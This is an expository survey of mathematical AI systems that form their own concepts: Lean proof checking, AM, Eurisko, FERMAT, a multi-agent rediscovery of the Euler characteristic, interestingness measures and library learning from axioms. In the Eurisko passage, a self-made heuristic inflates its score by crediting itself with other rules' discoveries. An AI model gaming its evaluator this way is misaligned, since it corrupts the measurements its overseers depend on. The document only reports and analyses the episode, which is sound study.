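# Checking, interpreting and directing mathematical AI systems that use their own concepts

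## What it means for a mathematical system to use its own concepts

Some AI systems that do mathematics use concepts that no person gave them, and such systems have existed since the 1970s. A system of this kind may find a proof whose steps no mathematician would have put in that order, store intermediate results it selected itself, or introduce new definitions. If it contains a neural network, training may also have produced internal patterns of numbers that represent something mathematical.

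A result from such a system can be correct without being what someone asked for. Even a correct result that someone did ask for may hold for reasons that no reader understands.

### Statement, definition, proof, lemma

A statement is a claim that is either true or false, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even". Proving this statement requires a definition of "even". A tutorial by the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024) defines a natural number n as even if n = r + r for some natural number r.

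A proof is a chain of steps that leads from definitions and known results to the statement being proved. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, then by definition a = s + s and b = t + t for some integers s and t. So a + b = (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t), which is an integer added to itself and therefore even. The regrouping step holds for any s and t, so a mathematician could prove it once and cite it in later proofs. A proved statement used mainly in other proofs is called a lemma.

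The way a concept is defined affects which proof is natural. Someone could define an even number as one whose last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The same numbers would be even, but the natural proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would be a table of 25 additions of last digits.

The argument above is a natural-language proof, in prose for people to read. A proof assistant is a program in which statements and proofs are code and the computer checks every step. Most recent AI mathematics uses the proof assistant Lean. Here is a three-line theorem in it, adapted from a logic example in the course notes of Buzzard (2024), in *Formalising Mathematics*:

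```
theorem from_P_to_Q (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hPQ : P → Q) : Q := by
  apply hPQ
  exact hP
```

The first line is the formal statement, which is the theorem's claim written in Lean. `P Q : Prop` introduces two propositions, P and Q. `hP : P` is the assumption, named hP, that P is true, and `hPQ : P → Q` is the assumption that P implies Q. The Q after the brackets is the conclusion, and `by` opens the proof with Q as the goal. Since P implies Q, it is enough to prove P, so the line `apply hPQ` changes the goal to P. The line `exact hP` supplies the assumption that P is true, and no goal remains.

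Even a proof this short isn't easy to read from the text alone. Buzzard makes the same complaint about his own version and tells students to run the proof and watch the list of assumptions and goals change from line to line.

Commands such as `apply` and `exact` are tactics. Each tactic produces part of a fully explicit proof, and a small program inside Lean, the kernel, does nothing but check that proof. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore cannot make a false theorem pass, so users need to trust the kernel rather than the tactics. This suits machine authors, because the result of the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or why.

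Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that its community writes and maintains. In August 2026 it contained 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions (many of them generated automatically), from 770 contributors, according to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026). It is deliberately one library, because any part of mathematics may prove useful to any other and the parts have to fit together. A lemma added for one project stays available to all later ones, so, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean becomes easier and faster to use the more researchers use it.

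### Four levels at which a concept can be machine-made

A system's vocabulary is the definitions, lemmas and operations it uses to state and solve problems. Systems differ a lot in how much of that vocabulary comes from the machine.

In the mildest case, people write the statement, the definitions and the library, and the machine supplies only the proof steps by searching for a sequence that the kernel accepts. A reader can verify each line of such a proof and still not see why anyone would try it, because the text contains no plan.

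A system may also choose its own lemmas. Each one can be stated entirely in familiar words, like "prime" and "divides", in which case the machine's contribution is the choice of which facts to isolate and keep. Storing useful lemmas can make proofs much easier to find. If a prover has about b options at each step and the proof is D steps long, blind search takes on the order of b^D attempts. With 100 options and 20 steps, that is 10^40. A stored lemma that shortens the proof to 10 steps reduces it to 10^20. But every stored lemma is one more option to consider at every later step, so a system that keeps everything ends up with too many options to search effectively. Some collections of machine-written lemmas already extend beyond single proofs. Rothgang lists Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib.

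Definitions go deeper, because a new definition changes what the statements themselves look like. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a formula, taken from work on program libraries, for how much a new abstraction A is worth to a body of existing definitions P:

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A)

Suppose that cost means the number of symbols, and that a pattern of 10 symbols occurs 50 times. Giving it a one-symbol name removes 500 symbols and adds 60 (10 for the definition and 50 for the uses), a saving of 440. If the pattern occurs only once, naming it adds one symbol overall. The formula does not include whether people have a word for the pattern or would want one. A system that maximises U will get definitions that suit its own problems, and whether they also suit a mathematician depends on how similar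 the mathematician's problems are to the system's.

An internal representation is a pattern of numbers inside a neural network that stands for something the network has learned, whereas steps, lemmas and definitions exist as text. In *The Second Machine Turn*, Asvin G. (2025) imagines a network that treats compactness in topology (a property that lets mathematicians handle certain infinite spaces by finite means) much as it treats finiteness, without any definition linking the two. The essay argues that such implicit knowledge stays tied to the settings in which the network acquired it, and that nobody can repair it piece by piece. By contrast, Andrew Wiles could find and repair the gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because its parts were explicit. Asvin G.'s argument is based on how networks work in general, not on an experiment. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network's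 internal representations mean and how the network computes with them, including how far people can get a usable concept out of it.

A system can use unfamiliar concepts at one level but not another. A network with many undeciphered representations can output a proof that uses only standard Mathlib lemmas and reads normally. A program with no neural network can also invent definitions that puzzle everyone.

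### Length and unfamiliar vocabulary

When people call a machine proof incomprehensible, they may mean that it is too long or that it uses concepts they don't know, which are separate obstacles.

Confirming that every even number from 4 to a billion is a sum of two primes requires only school arithmetic, but there are about half a billion cases, so the only obstacle is length. Asvin G. puts the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbours must differ) in roughly this class, because it established the result but gave people no concept they could understand and reuse.

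The opposite case can fit on one line. For the theorem about even sums, ZIB shows that Lean's search command suggests a one-line proof based on the library theorem `Int.even_add`, which states that a sum is even exactly when its two terms are both even or both odd. A reader who knows that theorem immediately sees why the proof works, but one who doesn't will learn less from the one-line proof than from the longer proof with s and t.

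Unfamiliar definitions can make mathematics hard to understand. Software can in principle replace each defined word by its definition until only basic terms remain, but the result can be too long to read. If thirty definitions are stacked on one notion, each using the one below twice, the last contains more than a billion copies of that notion when fully unfolded. Human mathematics is layered in this way too. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 had about 600 lines and expands to a length of about 10^104 in basic Lean terms. That figure is for a tree form, which repeats a shared part at each use, so it overstates the amount of distinct reasoning. Still, people understand the theorem by first learning the intermediate concepts, over years, rather than by unfolding it.

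Barkeshli and colleagues expect machines to be in the same position. An agent a billion times faster than a person still couldn't handle a proof of 10^100 lines, so it too will have to look for parts of mathematics where good definitions make proofs short. This is mildly encouraging for human readers, since it suggests that machine proofs will contain concepts as well as calculation. It gives much less reason to expect those concepts to be the ones people use. They also note that different reasoners find different abstractions useful, and that proof assistant libraries are already full of lemmas people consider too trivial to state.

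### Checking, interpreting, directing

*Checking* succeeds when people have good grounds to believe that a result is true and that it is the result they asked for. The Lean manual keeps these apart, as the question whether a theorem has a valid proof and the question what its statement means. For validity it describes a ladder of tests:

- A mark in the editor shows that the kernel accepted the proof, although it appears even if something the proof depends on is unfinished.
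- A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such gaps.
- A separate tool, lean4checker, replays the stored proofs through the kernel and catches code that slipped a theorem in unchecked.
- For untrusted authors, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a program called comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs written to deceive, so machine mathematics should get some of the strictest checks. Even those checks don't catch a mistake in the trusted statement.

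Such mistakes are easy to make, because formal definitions often differ from what their names suggest. Buzzard explains that Mathlib's square root on the real numbers returns a real number even for −1. This causes no contradiction, since the theorems about square roots require non-negative inputs. But somebody who forgets that condition when writing a statement may ask a different question from the one they intended. The risk grows with autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates natural-language mathematics into a formal language. The translation may compile without being faithful, that is, without keeping the original meaning. Rothgang warns that a reader of a certified paper would still have to review the definitions. If the system made those definitions itself, there may be no textbook to compare them with.

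*Interpreting* succeeds when a person can state what a machine-made concept means in terms that other people know, and can use that statement to predict how the system will apply the concept to new cases. The prediction tests the stated meaning, because a label that seems plausible after a few examples may prove wrong on the next. Interpreting succeeds more fully when a person can use the concept to solve a problem of their own. Checking requires none of this. If the kernel accepts a proof, a mathematician can be certain of the theorem without knowing why it is true.

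*Directing*, or steering, means influencing what a system works on or how it works, through its problems, vocabulary, instructions or evaluator. The evaluator is the program or rule that scores the system's outputs and so determines what the system searches for. Directing succeeds when the system answers questions that people care about, and a high score is only indirect evidence of that.

Knowing that a statement is true isn't enough to tell whether it is worth studying. In a deliberately silly example from Barkeshli and colleagues, a system starts with k true statements and, in each round, joins every pair of statements from the previous round with "and". Ignoring small factors, the count goes from k to k², k⁴ and k⁸. Ten statements become about 10^32 after five rounds, all true and none worth reading. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that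 Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but mathematicians still have to decide whether a theorem is interesting. Some researchers have tried to automate part of that decision with an interestingness measure, an evaluator that scores how worthwhile a concept or theorem is. Barkeshli and colleagues regard the general problem of rewarding a system for good abstractions as open.

### MathZero

How foreign a system's concepts are likely to be depends a good deal on what it starts with. In the extreme case, it starts with only the rules, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself. In *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, McAllester (2020) asked whether a "MathZero" could do the same for mathematics. The rules would be a formal foundation, such as the logic underlying a proof assistant.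 The objective is harder to specify, because mathematics has no equivalent of winning a game.

McAllester proposed classification, which means listing all the instances of a given concept and counting two as the same if they differ only in the labels on their parts. Mathematicians call such instances isomorphic. Two finite sets are isomorphic when their elements pair off exactly, so classifying finite sets gives the empty set, sets with one element, sets with two, and so on. This list is the natural numbers, so a system could arrive at numbers by classifying finite sets, without anyone supplying them. The paper develops the foundation and its rules for isomorphism, and leaves the learning system for others to build.

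A language model, by contrast, trains on textbooks, papers and human-written code, so its definitions, its notation and many of its criteria for what deserves proving come from people. Training still forms internal representations that nobody chose, but when such a model writes "compact", the word generally has the same meaning as in its sources. If a MathZero used a familiar concept, people would have to work out which one it was. The difference is one of degree, because people would still choose a MathZero's foundation and objective, and a foundation that already contains the natural numbers gives the system a great deal to start with. Barkeshli and colleagues reported that systems that learn from axioms had rediscovered significant concepts, though mostly in arithmetic and other elementary areas.

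In that April 2026 essay, Barkeshli and colleagues also wrote that there was not yet a generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow domains where discovery amounts to a computer search through a space fixed in advance. They thought a sceptic could still credit every joint discovery to the people involved. Their claim applies only to spring 2026, and they expected AI systems to start making their own discoveries very soon. They proposed two final tests for mathematical discovery. The first is solving a famous open problem, and the second is finding a concept that helps with such a problem or that people go on using in new directions. To test for continued use, they suggested tracking citations of the concept, which takes years.

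## AM, Eurisko and later programs that judge which concepts are interesting

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, formed mathematical concepts and ranked them by how interesting they were. It had no target theorem and could not prove theorems. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and made new ones by modifying and combining them. In a talk on the program, Lenat (1976) described concept formation as ordinary heuristic search, in which rules of thumb (heuristics) select the few candidates worth pursuing from a very large number.

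### How AM reached numbers and primes

AM kept a record for each concept, with slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, specialisations and numerical worth. Most slots were empty at the start. AM also kept an agenda of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and gave each a priority based on the reasons for doing it. It took the task with the highest priority and ran the heuristics that applied to it. The heuristics could fill a slot, create a concept or add tasks to the agenda. If a second heuristic proposed the same task for a new reason, AM raised the task's priority.

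AM's route to the natural numbers began with equality of lists:

1. AM looked for examples of equal lists by trying pairs, and hardly any were equal. One heuristic responded to a test that things rarely pass by looking for a weaker test.
2. One weaker test was whether two lists have the same length.
3. AM then looked for a standard form, meaning a way to rewrite lists so that two of them pass the weaker test exactly when their rewritten versions are identical. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this. Both (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) become (T, T, T).
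4. These strings of Ts behave like the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lenat recognised them and supplied the name.

Operations on collections then became arithmetic. Joining TT to TTT gives five Ts, which is addition. Writing one T for every pair with one element from each collection gives six, which is multiplication. Inverting multiplication gives the divisors of a number. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases of an interesting operation, so AM looked at numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, the primes, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have exactly two, and 4 and 9 have three. AM later conjectured from examples that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

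After this, AM ran out of good ideas. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat first favoured the explanation that AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Rules that work well for sets give little guidance about primes.

### Eurisko

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) proposed that a body of heuristics could find the new heuristics needed in a new field. Each heuristic in Eurisko had its own record and worth, and other heuristics could specialise, generalise or delete it. A heuristic gained worth when it contributed to valuable discoveries.

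The heuristics could manipulate that score because they could change the program that computed it. One machine-made heuristic quickly reached nearly the maximum worth, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually moved part of the code to a protected level that heuristics could not modify. Another heuristic classed all machine-made heuristics as bad and began removing them. Because it was also machine-made, it was among the first removed. Flawed scores have since caused similar problems in program search.

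Eurisko worked in eight domains, including set theory and the design of fleets for a naval war game, and its fleets won a tournament. While it was designing them, Lenat reviewed its results about twice a day, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He credited the win roughly 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Although Eurisko rewrote its own rules, much of the judgment about what was worthwhile came from Lenat.

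### Whose concepts were they?

Lenat and Brown later came to a different explanation of AM's success, which was that its concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language well suited to mathematics. The step from equality to length shows what they meant. Written in plain words rather than Lisp, the test for equal lists is:

```
same(x, y):
  if x or y is a single symbol (the empty list counts as one):
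      are x and y the same symbol?
  otherwise:
      same(first(x), first(y)) and same(rest(x), rest(y))
```

If a program deletes `same(first(x), first(y)) and` from the last line, the equality test stops comparing elements and only checks whether the lists are equally long. In most notations, cutting out a piece of a definition leaves nonsense. AM's edits often produced real mathematics because useful concepts were only a few edits apart in Lisp, but this became less true as the definitions grew longer. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded from Eurisko that a discovery program needs a close coupling between the form of its definitions and their meaning. He also noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM.

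If this diagnosis is right, AM's concepts were its own only in a limited sense. Nobody programmed AM to examine numbers with two divisors, but people had designed a language in which such concepts are easy to reach, and then started the program in a part of mathematics where that language works especially well.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used AM as an example of research built around a large, impressive program whose theoretical content is unclear, and they found its techniques obscure. Lenat admitted some sloppiness in his account and agreed with their call for better reporting. Their criticism means that the published account can't settle whether the concepts were AM's own. For example, the search for a standard form is what turns "same length" into numbers. If Lenat wrote that operation with numbers in mind, he supplied much of the discovery, and a reader needs the full details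 of the program to rule this out. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, recalled that the work had attracted so much attention because its progress appeared so spectacular.

### FERMAT: searching for the measure itself

Lenat wrote AM's criteria for interesting concepts by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a program search for such criteria instead. Their environment, FERMAT, follows an earlier system called HR in building concepts with a small set of rules, whereas AM used 243 heuristics by their count. FERMAT has nine rules that produce definitions and four that produce conjectures. For example, the rule Exists takes the relation "y = x × z" and gives "there is some z with y = x × z", which means that x divides y. The rule Specialize then fixes x at 2 and gives the even numbers. An automatic prover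 called Z3 has two seconds to prove or refute each conjecture.

An interestingness measure in this system is a short Python program that takes a concept and the theory built so far and returns a number, which is used to choose what to develop next. To grade a measure, Tsoukalas and colleagues let it guide FERMAT in 60-second runs and counted how many items on a fixed list FERMAT produced. The list for number theory had 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. A second list had 67 items about a finite field with 27 elements, which is a system of only 27 numbers in which the four arithmetic operations work.

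The search method, EvoAbstract, uses a language model (GPT-4o-mini) to write new measures based on the best ones so far, over 64 rounds. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful pieces of successful measures and stores them for reuse. The version without this step is essentially FunSearch, a program-search method from DeepMind. The baselines were random choice, measures that HR's designers wrote by hand, and 64 measures that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt each. The table gives the average number of listed items found per run.

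| Measure | Start: zero, successor, equality | Start: basic arithmetic | Start: finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's "comprehensibility" | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Comprehensibility, the best of the handwritten measures, is 1 divided by the number of steps used to build the concept. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved measures found more than twice as many listed items as comprehensibility did. Storing reusable pieces made little difference. EvoAbstract, which stores them, had a small lead over FunSearch when starting from basic arithmetic, with a standard deviation of 10.50 across four runs, but did worse from the other two starting points. The stored pieces helped early on, but the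 language model then kept reusing them and produced less varied measures. The stored pieces did make the final programs easier to read.

The experiment used the same list to select the evolved measures and to grade them, whereas HR's measures had no such tuning. It shows that a search can fit a measure to a textbook, but not that the measure would identify good concepts missing from the textbook. Even the best average was about 13% of the list, which contained some concepts more than once because FERMAT can reach them by different routes.

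Starting from zero, successor and equality, the system developed addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. FERMAT's rules would then have let it define the primes in one more step, by fixing that count at 2. Yet Tsoukalas and colleagues report primality only for runs that started with basic arithmetic. By the time primality appeared, the theory was often so large that the system rarely did anything useful with the concept. The best interestingness measures also scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements.

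### Recovering the Euler characteristic

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, kept the desired concepts out of the reward. They tested whether a system would arrive at the Euler characteristic and relate it to holes in a surface. For a solid with V vertices, E edges and F faces, the Euler characteristic is V − E + F. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler conjectured in 1758 that the value was always 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole.

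The modern explanation uses three numbers, called the Betti numbers. For a surface, b₀ is the number of separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes if the surface has two sides, and b₂ is 1 if the surface is connected and has two sides. The theorem is that V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂, so a sphere gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and a torus (a ring-shaped surface) gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

The system saw surfaces cut into triangles and stored as two tables, one recording which vertices bound each edge and the other which edges bound each triangle. Each table has a rank (its number of independent columns) and a nullity (its remaining columns). Write r₁ and n₁ for the first table and r₂ and n₂ for the second. Then

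- E = r₁ + n₁ and F = r₂ + n₂
- b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = n₁ − r₂ and b₂ = n₂

Substituting the first line into V − E + F gives (V − r₁) − (n₁ − r₂) + n₂, which is b₀ − b₁ + b₂. The proof is short once somebody has thought of these combinations. The system received V, E, F, the ranks and the nullities, but not the combinations.

Two agents played against each other. The Conjecturing agent controlled a program that built formulas from the given quantities with arithmetic, "and", "implies" and "not", and kept those that fit the data. The Skeptical agent changed how much weight each surface had, for instance by bringing in counterexamples. The system tried to prove each conjecture in Lean. If it proved a non-trivial one, the episode ended, and the Conjecturing agent received a large reward and the Skeptical agent an equal penalty. Longer statements earned a small bonus. The reward was not explicitly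 based on the Euler characteristic or Betti numbers.

Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In the setting closest to Euler's, with only spheres and tori, the formula-builder alone made 750 statements, and none contained V − E + F or b₁. In the full system, 2.5% of statements contained V − E + F, 5.7% contained b₁, and 12.7% of the proved statements contained at least one of them. This share of proved statements fell to 7.0% without any reward for proof and to 5.9% without the Skeptical agent. The two agents and the proof reward therefore helped with b₁ and with proved results, but they made no clear difference to how often V − E + F appeared, which was about 2.4% in both reduced versions.

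One successful statement was that if n₁ + 1 = F, then V − E + F is not 0. For example, a tetrahedron has V = 4, E = 6, F = 4 and n₁ = 3, so n₁ + 1 = F and V − E + F = 2. On a connected two-sided surface, n₁ + 1 = F holds exactly when b₁ = 0, so the statement means that a surface with no holes has a non-zero Euler characteristic. This is true but weaker than Euler's result that the characteristic equals 2.

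People also did the translation. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the result as a rediscovery, within certain limits, of homology, the theory behind Betti numbers. The system wrote a condition equivalent to b₁ = 0, but it did not define b₁, name it or store it for later use. People had also chosen the tables and given the system their ranks and nullities. The researchers acknowledge that it was itself a historical breakthrough to see that this algebra encodes the shape of a surface. As with AM's Lisp, the system did the search, but in a vocabulary that already made the answer easier to find.

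### Comparing measures with what mathematicians select

None of these projects checked its measure against a wide range of human judgements. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, preprint, November 2026) did so for 237,115 handwritten theorems in Mathlib. It used results that mathematicians had already singled out: 3,205 theorems marked as main results in a file's documentation, theorems on four curated lists, and 1,684 theorems referred to by name in the documentation. These groups overlap very little.

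Gangloff computed features of each theorem's statement, proof and dependencies, and fitted a weighted sum of these features to each kind of selection. A measure's score is the chance that it ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same area of mathematics. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
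| Longest chain of results underneath | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other results | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the combination, which is a problem for systems that rely on one measure. Adding data on a theorem's later use did not improve on the features known when it was proved. When the language model was also given the proof, it did as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey.

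Most of the preference was common to all the groups. On marked theorems, one shared set of weights scored 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to that group alone, so the shared weights kept 91% of the improvement over the chance level of 0.5. They kept 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems. Using separate weights for areas of mathematics such as algebra and probability did not help. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on deep chains of results from several areas.

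HR's comprehensibility measure does the opposite, giving higher scores to concepts built in few steps. Both preferences can be right in their own setting, since FERMAT had 60 seconds to find a beginner's vocabulary and Gangloff studied finished theorems in a mature library. But a system that kept using its early measure would probably overlook many results that mathematicians later mark as important.

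The shared weights also worked partly outside Mathlib. On a well-known list of 100 theorems in Metamath, a separate proof library, they scored 0.769, close to the 0.778 scored by weights fitted to Metamath. But they scored only 0.416, worse than chance, on Metamath results whose names don't come from a person, such as the commutative law.

### Steering, or returning to human concepts

Fitting a measure to human choices does steer a system, at least among theorems stated in a vocabulary that people already use. Gangloff's weights partly carried over to another community's library, and a model trained on past versions of Mathlib's curated lists gave high ranks to theorems that curators added up to two and a half years later. The language model did better on that test, but most of the later additions belong to the canon, which it had already learned. Gangloff therefore interprets the test as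 predicting what curators will list more than where research will go. Even so, such weights could help choose which of a prover's thousand new lemmas to show a mathematician first.

The evidence is weaker for statements that a machine would produce on its own. Somebody thought every theorem in Mathlib, selected or not, was worth including, so the study mostly compares good results with ordinary ones. Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants of selected theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the real theorem first in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice, and that small gain did not carry over to new types of variant.

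The bias towards human concepts is stronger when a system is judging new concepts. FERMAT's reward is 1 for an item on its list of human concepts and 0 for anything else, so the search rewards an important new definition no more than a worthless one. The evolved measure of interestingness might still score the important one highly, because it uses general features and doesn't contain the list. A fair test would be to remove part of the list, such as everything about primes, before the search and then check whether the measure still favours those concepts. Mathematicians could also examine the highest-scoring definitions that appear on no list.

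Gangloff's results for definitions suggest that such a measure would struggle. Features available when somebody writes a definition scored only 0.609 at identifying those that Mathlib's authors mark as main definitions, and the language model scored 0.549. Weights learned from theorems scored 0.522, almost chance. Later use of the definition was the best predictor, at 0.677. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give a general reason to expect this, which they call the verifier gap. A new concept can make new problems possible to state, and a score fixed in advance covers only the old ones. They argue that a system may have to keep some apparently useless concepts until a use appears.

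Gangloff similarly suggests that an exploring system keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. The judgement then depends heavily on whose use is counted. Mathematicians take time to adopt new concepts, and at first they mostly use ones they can already understand. The system's own use can be measured quickly, for instance by compression (the symbols a definition saves), but this measure favours definitions that suit the system's own problems. It also needs protection of the kind Lenat added to Eurisko, where one heuristic built up an excellent record by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries.

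## Agents that build a theorem library from bare axioms

A system that starts with only axioms has no textbook showing which results matter, so it has to judge a theorem by how much it helps in the system's later proofs. Researchers call storing and reusing results *library learning*. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) built an agent that does this in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". They gave it no theorem library, example proofs or mathematical text.

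### Three axioms and one rule

The agent starts with three axioms. The letters stand for any formulas, → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

- Ax1: A → (B → A). If A is true, it is still true when B is assumed as well.
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). If A gives "B implies C", and A also gives B, then A gives C.
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A). If B would be false whenever A is false, then B implies A.

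The only rule of inference is modus ponens (MP), which derives Y from X and X → Y. These axioms and MP are enough to prove every valid formula of propositional logic.

The agent builds a proof on a stack, which is a pile of formulas. An axiom action puts a copy of that axiom on top. The MP action takes the top formula as X → Y and the one below it as X, fills in letters until the two versions of X match, and replaces both formulas with Y. The proof of A → A is Ax1 Ax1 Ax2 MP MP:

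1. The first three actions stack two copies of Ax1 with Ax2 on top.
2. The first MP matches the opening part of Ax2, A → (B → C), with A → (B → A). They agree if C is A. The rest of Ax2 is then (A → B) → (A → A).
3. The second MP has to match A → B with the other copy of Ax1. Each copy has its own letters, so this one can be written A → (D → A). The two agree if B is D → A, which leaves A → A.

### How human problems enter the agent's vocabulary

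Ota and colleagues tested the agent on 30 problems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook, using a list from Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Kleene's problems use "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" and "if and only if" (↔). The agent's formulas contain only implication and falsity, written ⊥, so the other symbols become abbreviations:

- ¬A is A → ⊥
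- A ∨ B is (A → ⊥) → B
- A ∧ B is (A → (B → ⊥)) → ⊥
- A ↔ B is (A → B) ∧ (B → A), with ∧ rewritten as above

One of the problems is (A ↔ B) → (B → A). Replacing ↔ gives

((A → B) ∧ (B → A)) → (B → A)

and replacing ∧ gives

(((A → B) → ((B → A) → ⊥)) → ⊥) → (B → A)

In the middle version, a reader can see that the theorem takes one half of a pair. The last version has the same truth conditions but no longer shows the pair, because its assumption is roughly "it is absurd that A → B should make B → A absurd". Translation also makes formulas much longer. Kleene's problem ¬¬(A ∧ B) ↔ (¬¬A ∧ ¬¬B) has 13 symbols, not counting brackets, and its translation has 59.

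The translation also merges ideas that people keep apart. The law that "or" works in either order, (A ∨ B) → (B ∨ A), becomes (¬A → B) → (¬B → A), which Kleene lists as a law about negation. Someone who found this formula in the agent's library couldn't tell which of the two laws it represented. The agent can't reintroduce "and" or "or", because it stores only theorems, not definitions. In the first section's terms, its lemmas are machine-made but written in a language people chose.

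### From accidental theorems to lemmas

A proof attempt lasts at most seven actions. The agent draws a goal at random from a store of theorems it has already reached. Random play fills this store at the start. A neural network takes the goal and the stack as input and selects each action. Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem, whether or not it was the goal.

Suppose the goal is A → A and the agent plays Ax1 Ax1 MP. It gets B → (C → (D → C)), which means that anything implies Ax1. The attempt missed its goal but proved another theorem. The agent adds this theorem to the store as a future goal, and trains on the three actions as examples of what to do when that theorem is the goal. This technique, known as hindsight relabelling, lets the agent learn from failed attempts without anyone supplying a reward.

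After 25 rounds of 8,192 attempts, the algorithm selects lemmas from the store by generality and low reprovability. For generality, it drops any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, it drops (A → B) → (A → B) because A → A already covers it. For low reprovability, it ranks theorems by the agent's estimated chance of proving them again, lowest first. If a theorem has been the agent's goal n times and the agent has proved it m times, the estimate is (m + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 stop a single failure from counting too much. The estimate is 1/3 after one failed attempt and 1/20 after 18 failures in a row.

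Each selected lemma becomes a new action that puts the theorem on the stack as if it were an axiom. Ota and colleagues then train a new network with the larger set of actions and repeat the process. They added 38 lemmas over six generations (20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0). Each lemma is stored with its proof, so a proof that uses lemmas can be expanded into one that uses only the axioms, and then checked.

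Lemmas let an agent prove more with seven actions, which have room for four formulas and three uses of MP. In the second generation, each formula can be a lemma with its own seven-step proof, so the expanded proof can have 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 steps. By the sixth generation, the limit is 8,191 steps.

Neither test checks whether later proofs use a lemma. A theorem that is hard to prove again saves a lot of work only if the agent needs it later, and the agent may never need it. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had tested for use more directly, by measuring how often later proofs reuse a theorem and how much more likely it makes those proofs.

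### What the agent proved

The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of the 30 Kleene problems in the benchmark (30%). At least five of the nine can be identified, and they are easy. Two are the axioms Ax1 and Ax3, which take one action each, and a third is A → A. The other two became lemmas in the agent's library: ¬A → (A → B) (anything follows from a contradiction) and (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)) (implications can be chained). Both have seven-action proofs from the axioms. The agent can therefore have needed its stored lemmas for at most four of the nine problems.

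For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved about 23% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting. It had one attempt at each, whereas the agent made more than a million attempts over its six generations. Ota and colleagues use the comparison only to show that proofs in this system are hard to find, and do not claim that their agent is generally better than language models.

They then included the agent's lemmas in prompts to language models. Success rates rose for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 at its low, medium and high settings. At least two of the lemmas are themselves benchmark problems, so some of this gain may have come from models citing those lemmas. Stronger evidence that the lemmas help comes from three problems that GPT-5 failed at its highest setting without them but solved with them.

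One was A → (¬A → B), for which GPT-5 used two lemmas:

- Thm1: ¬A → (A → B)
- Thm2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

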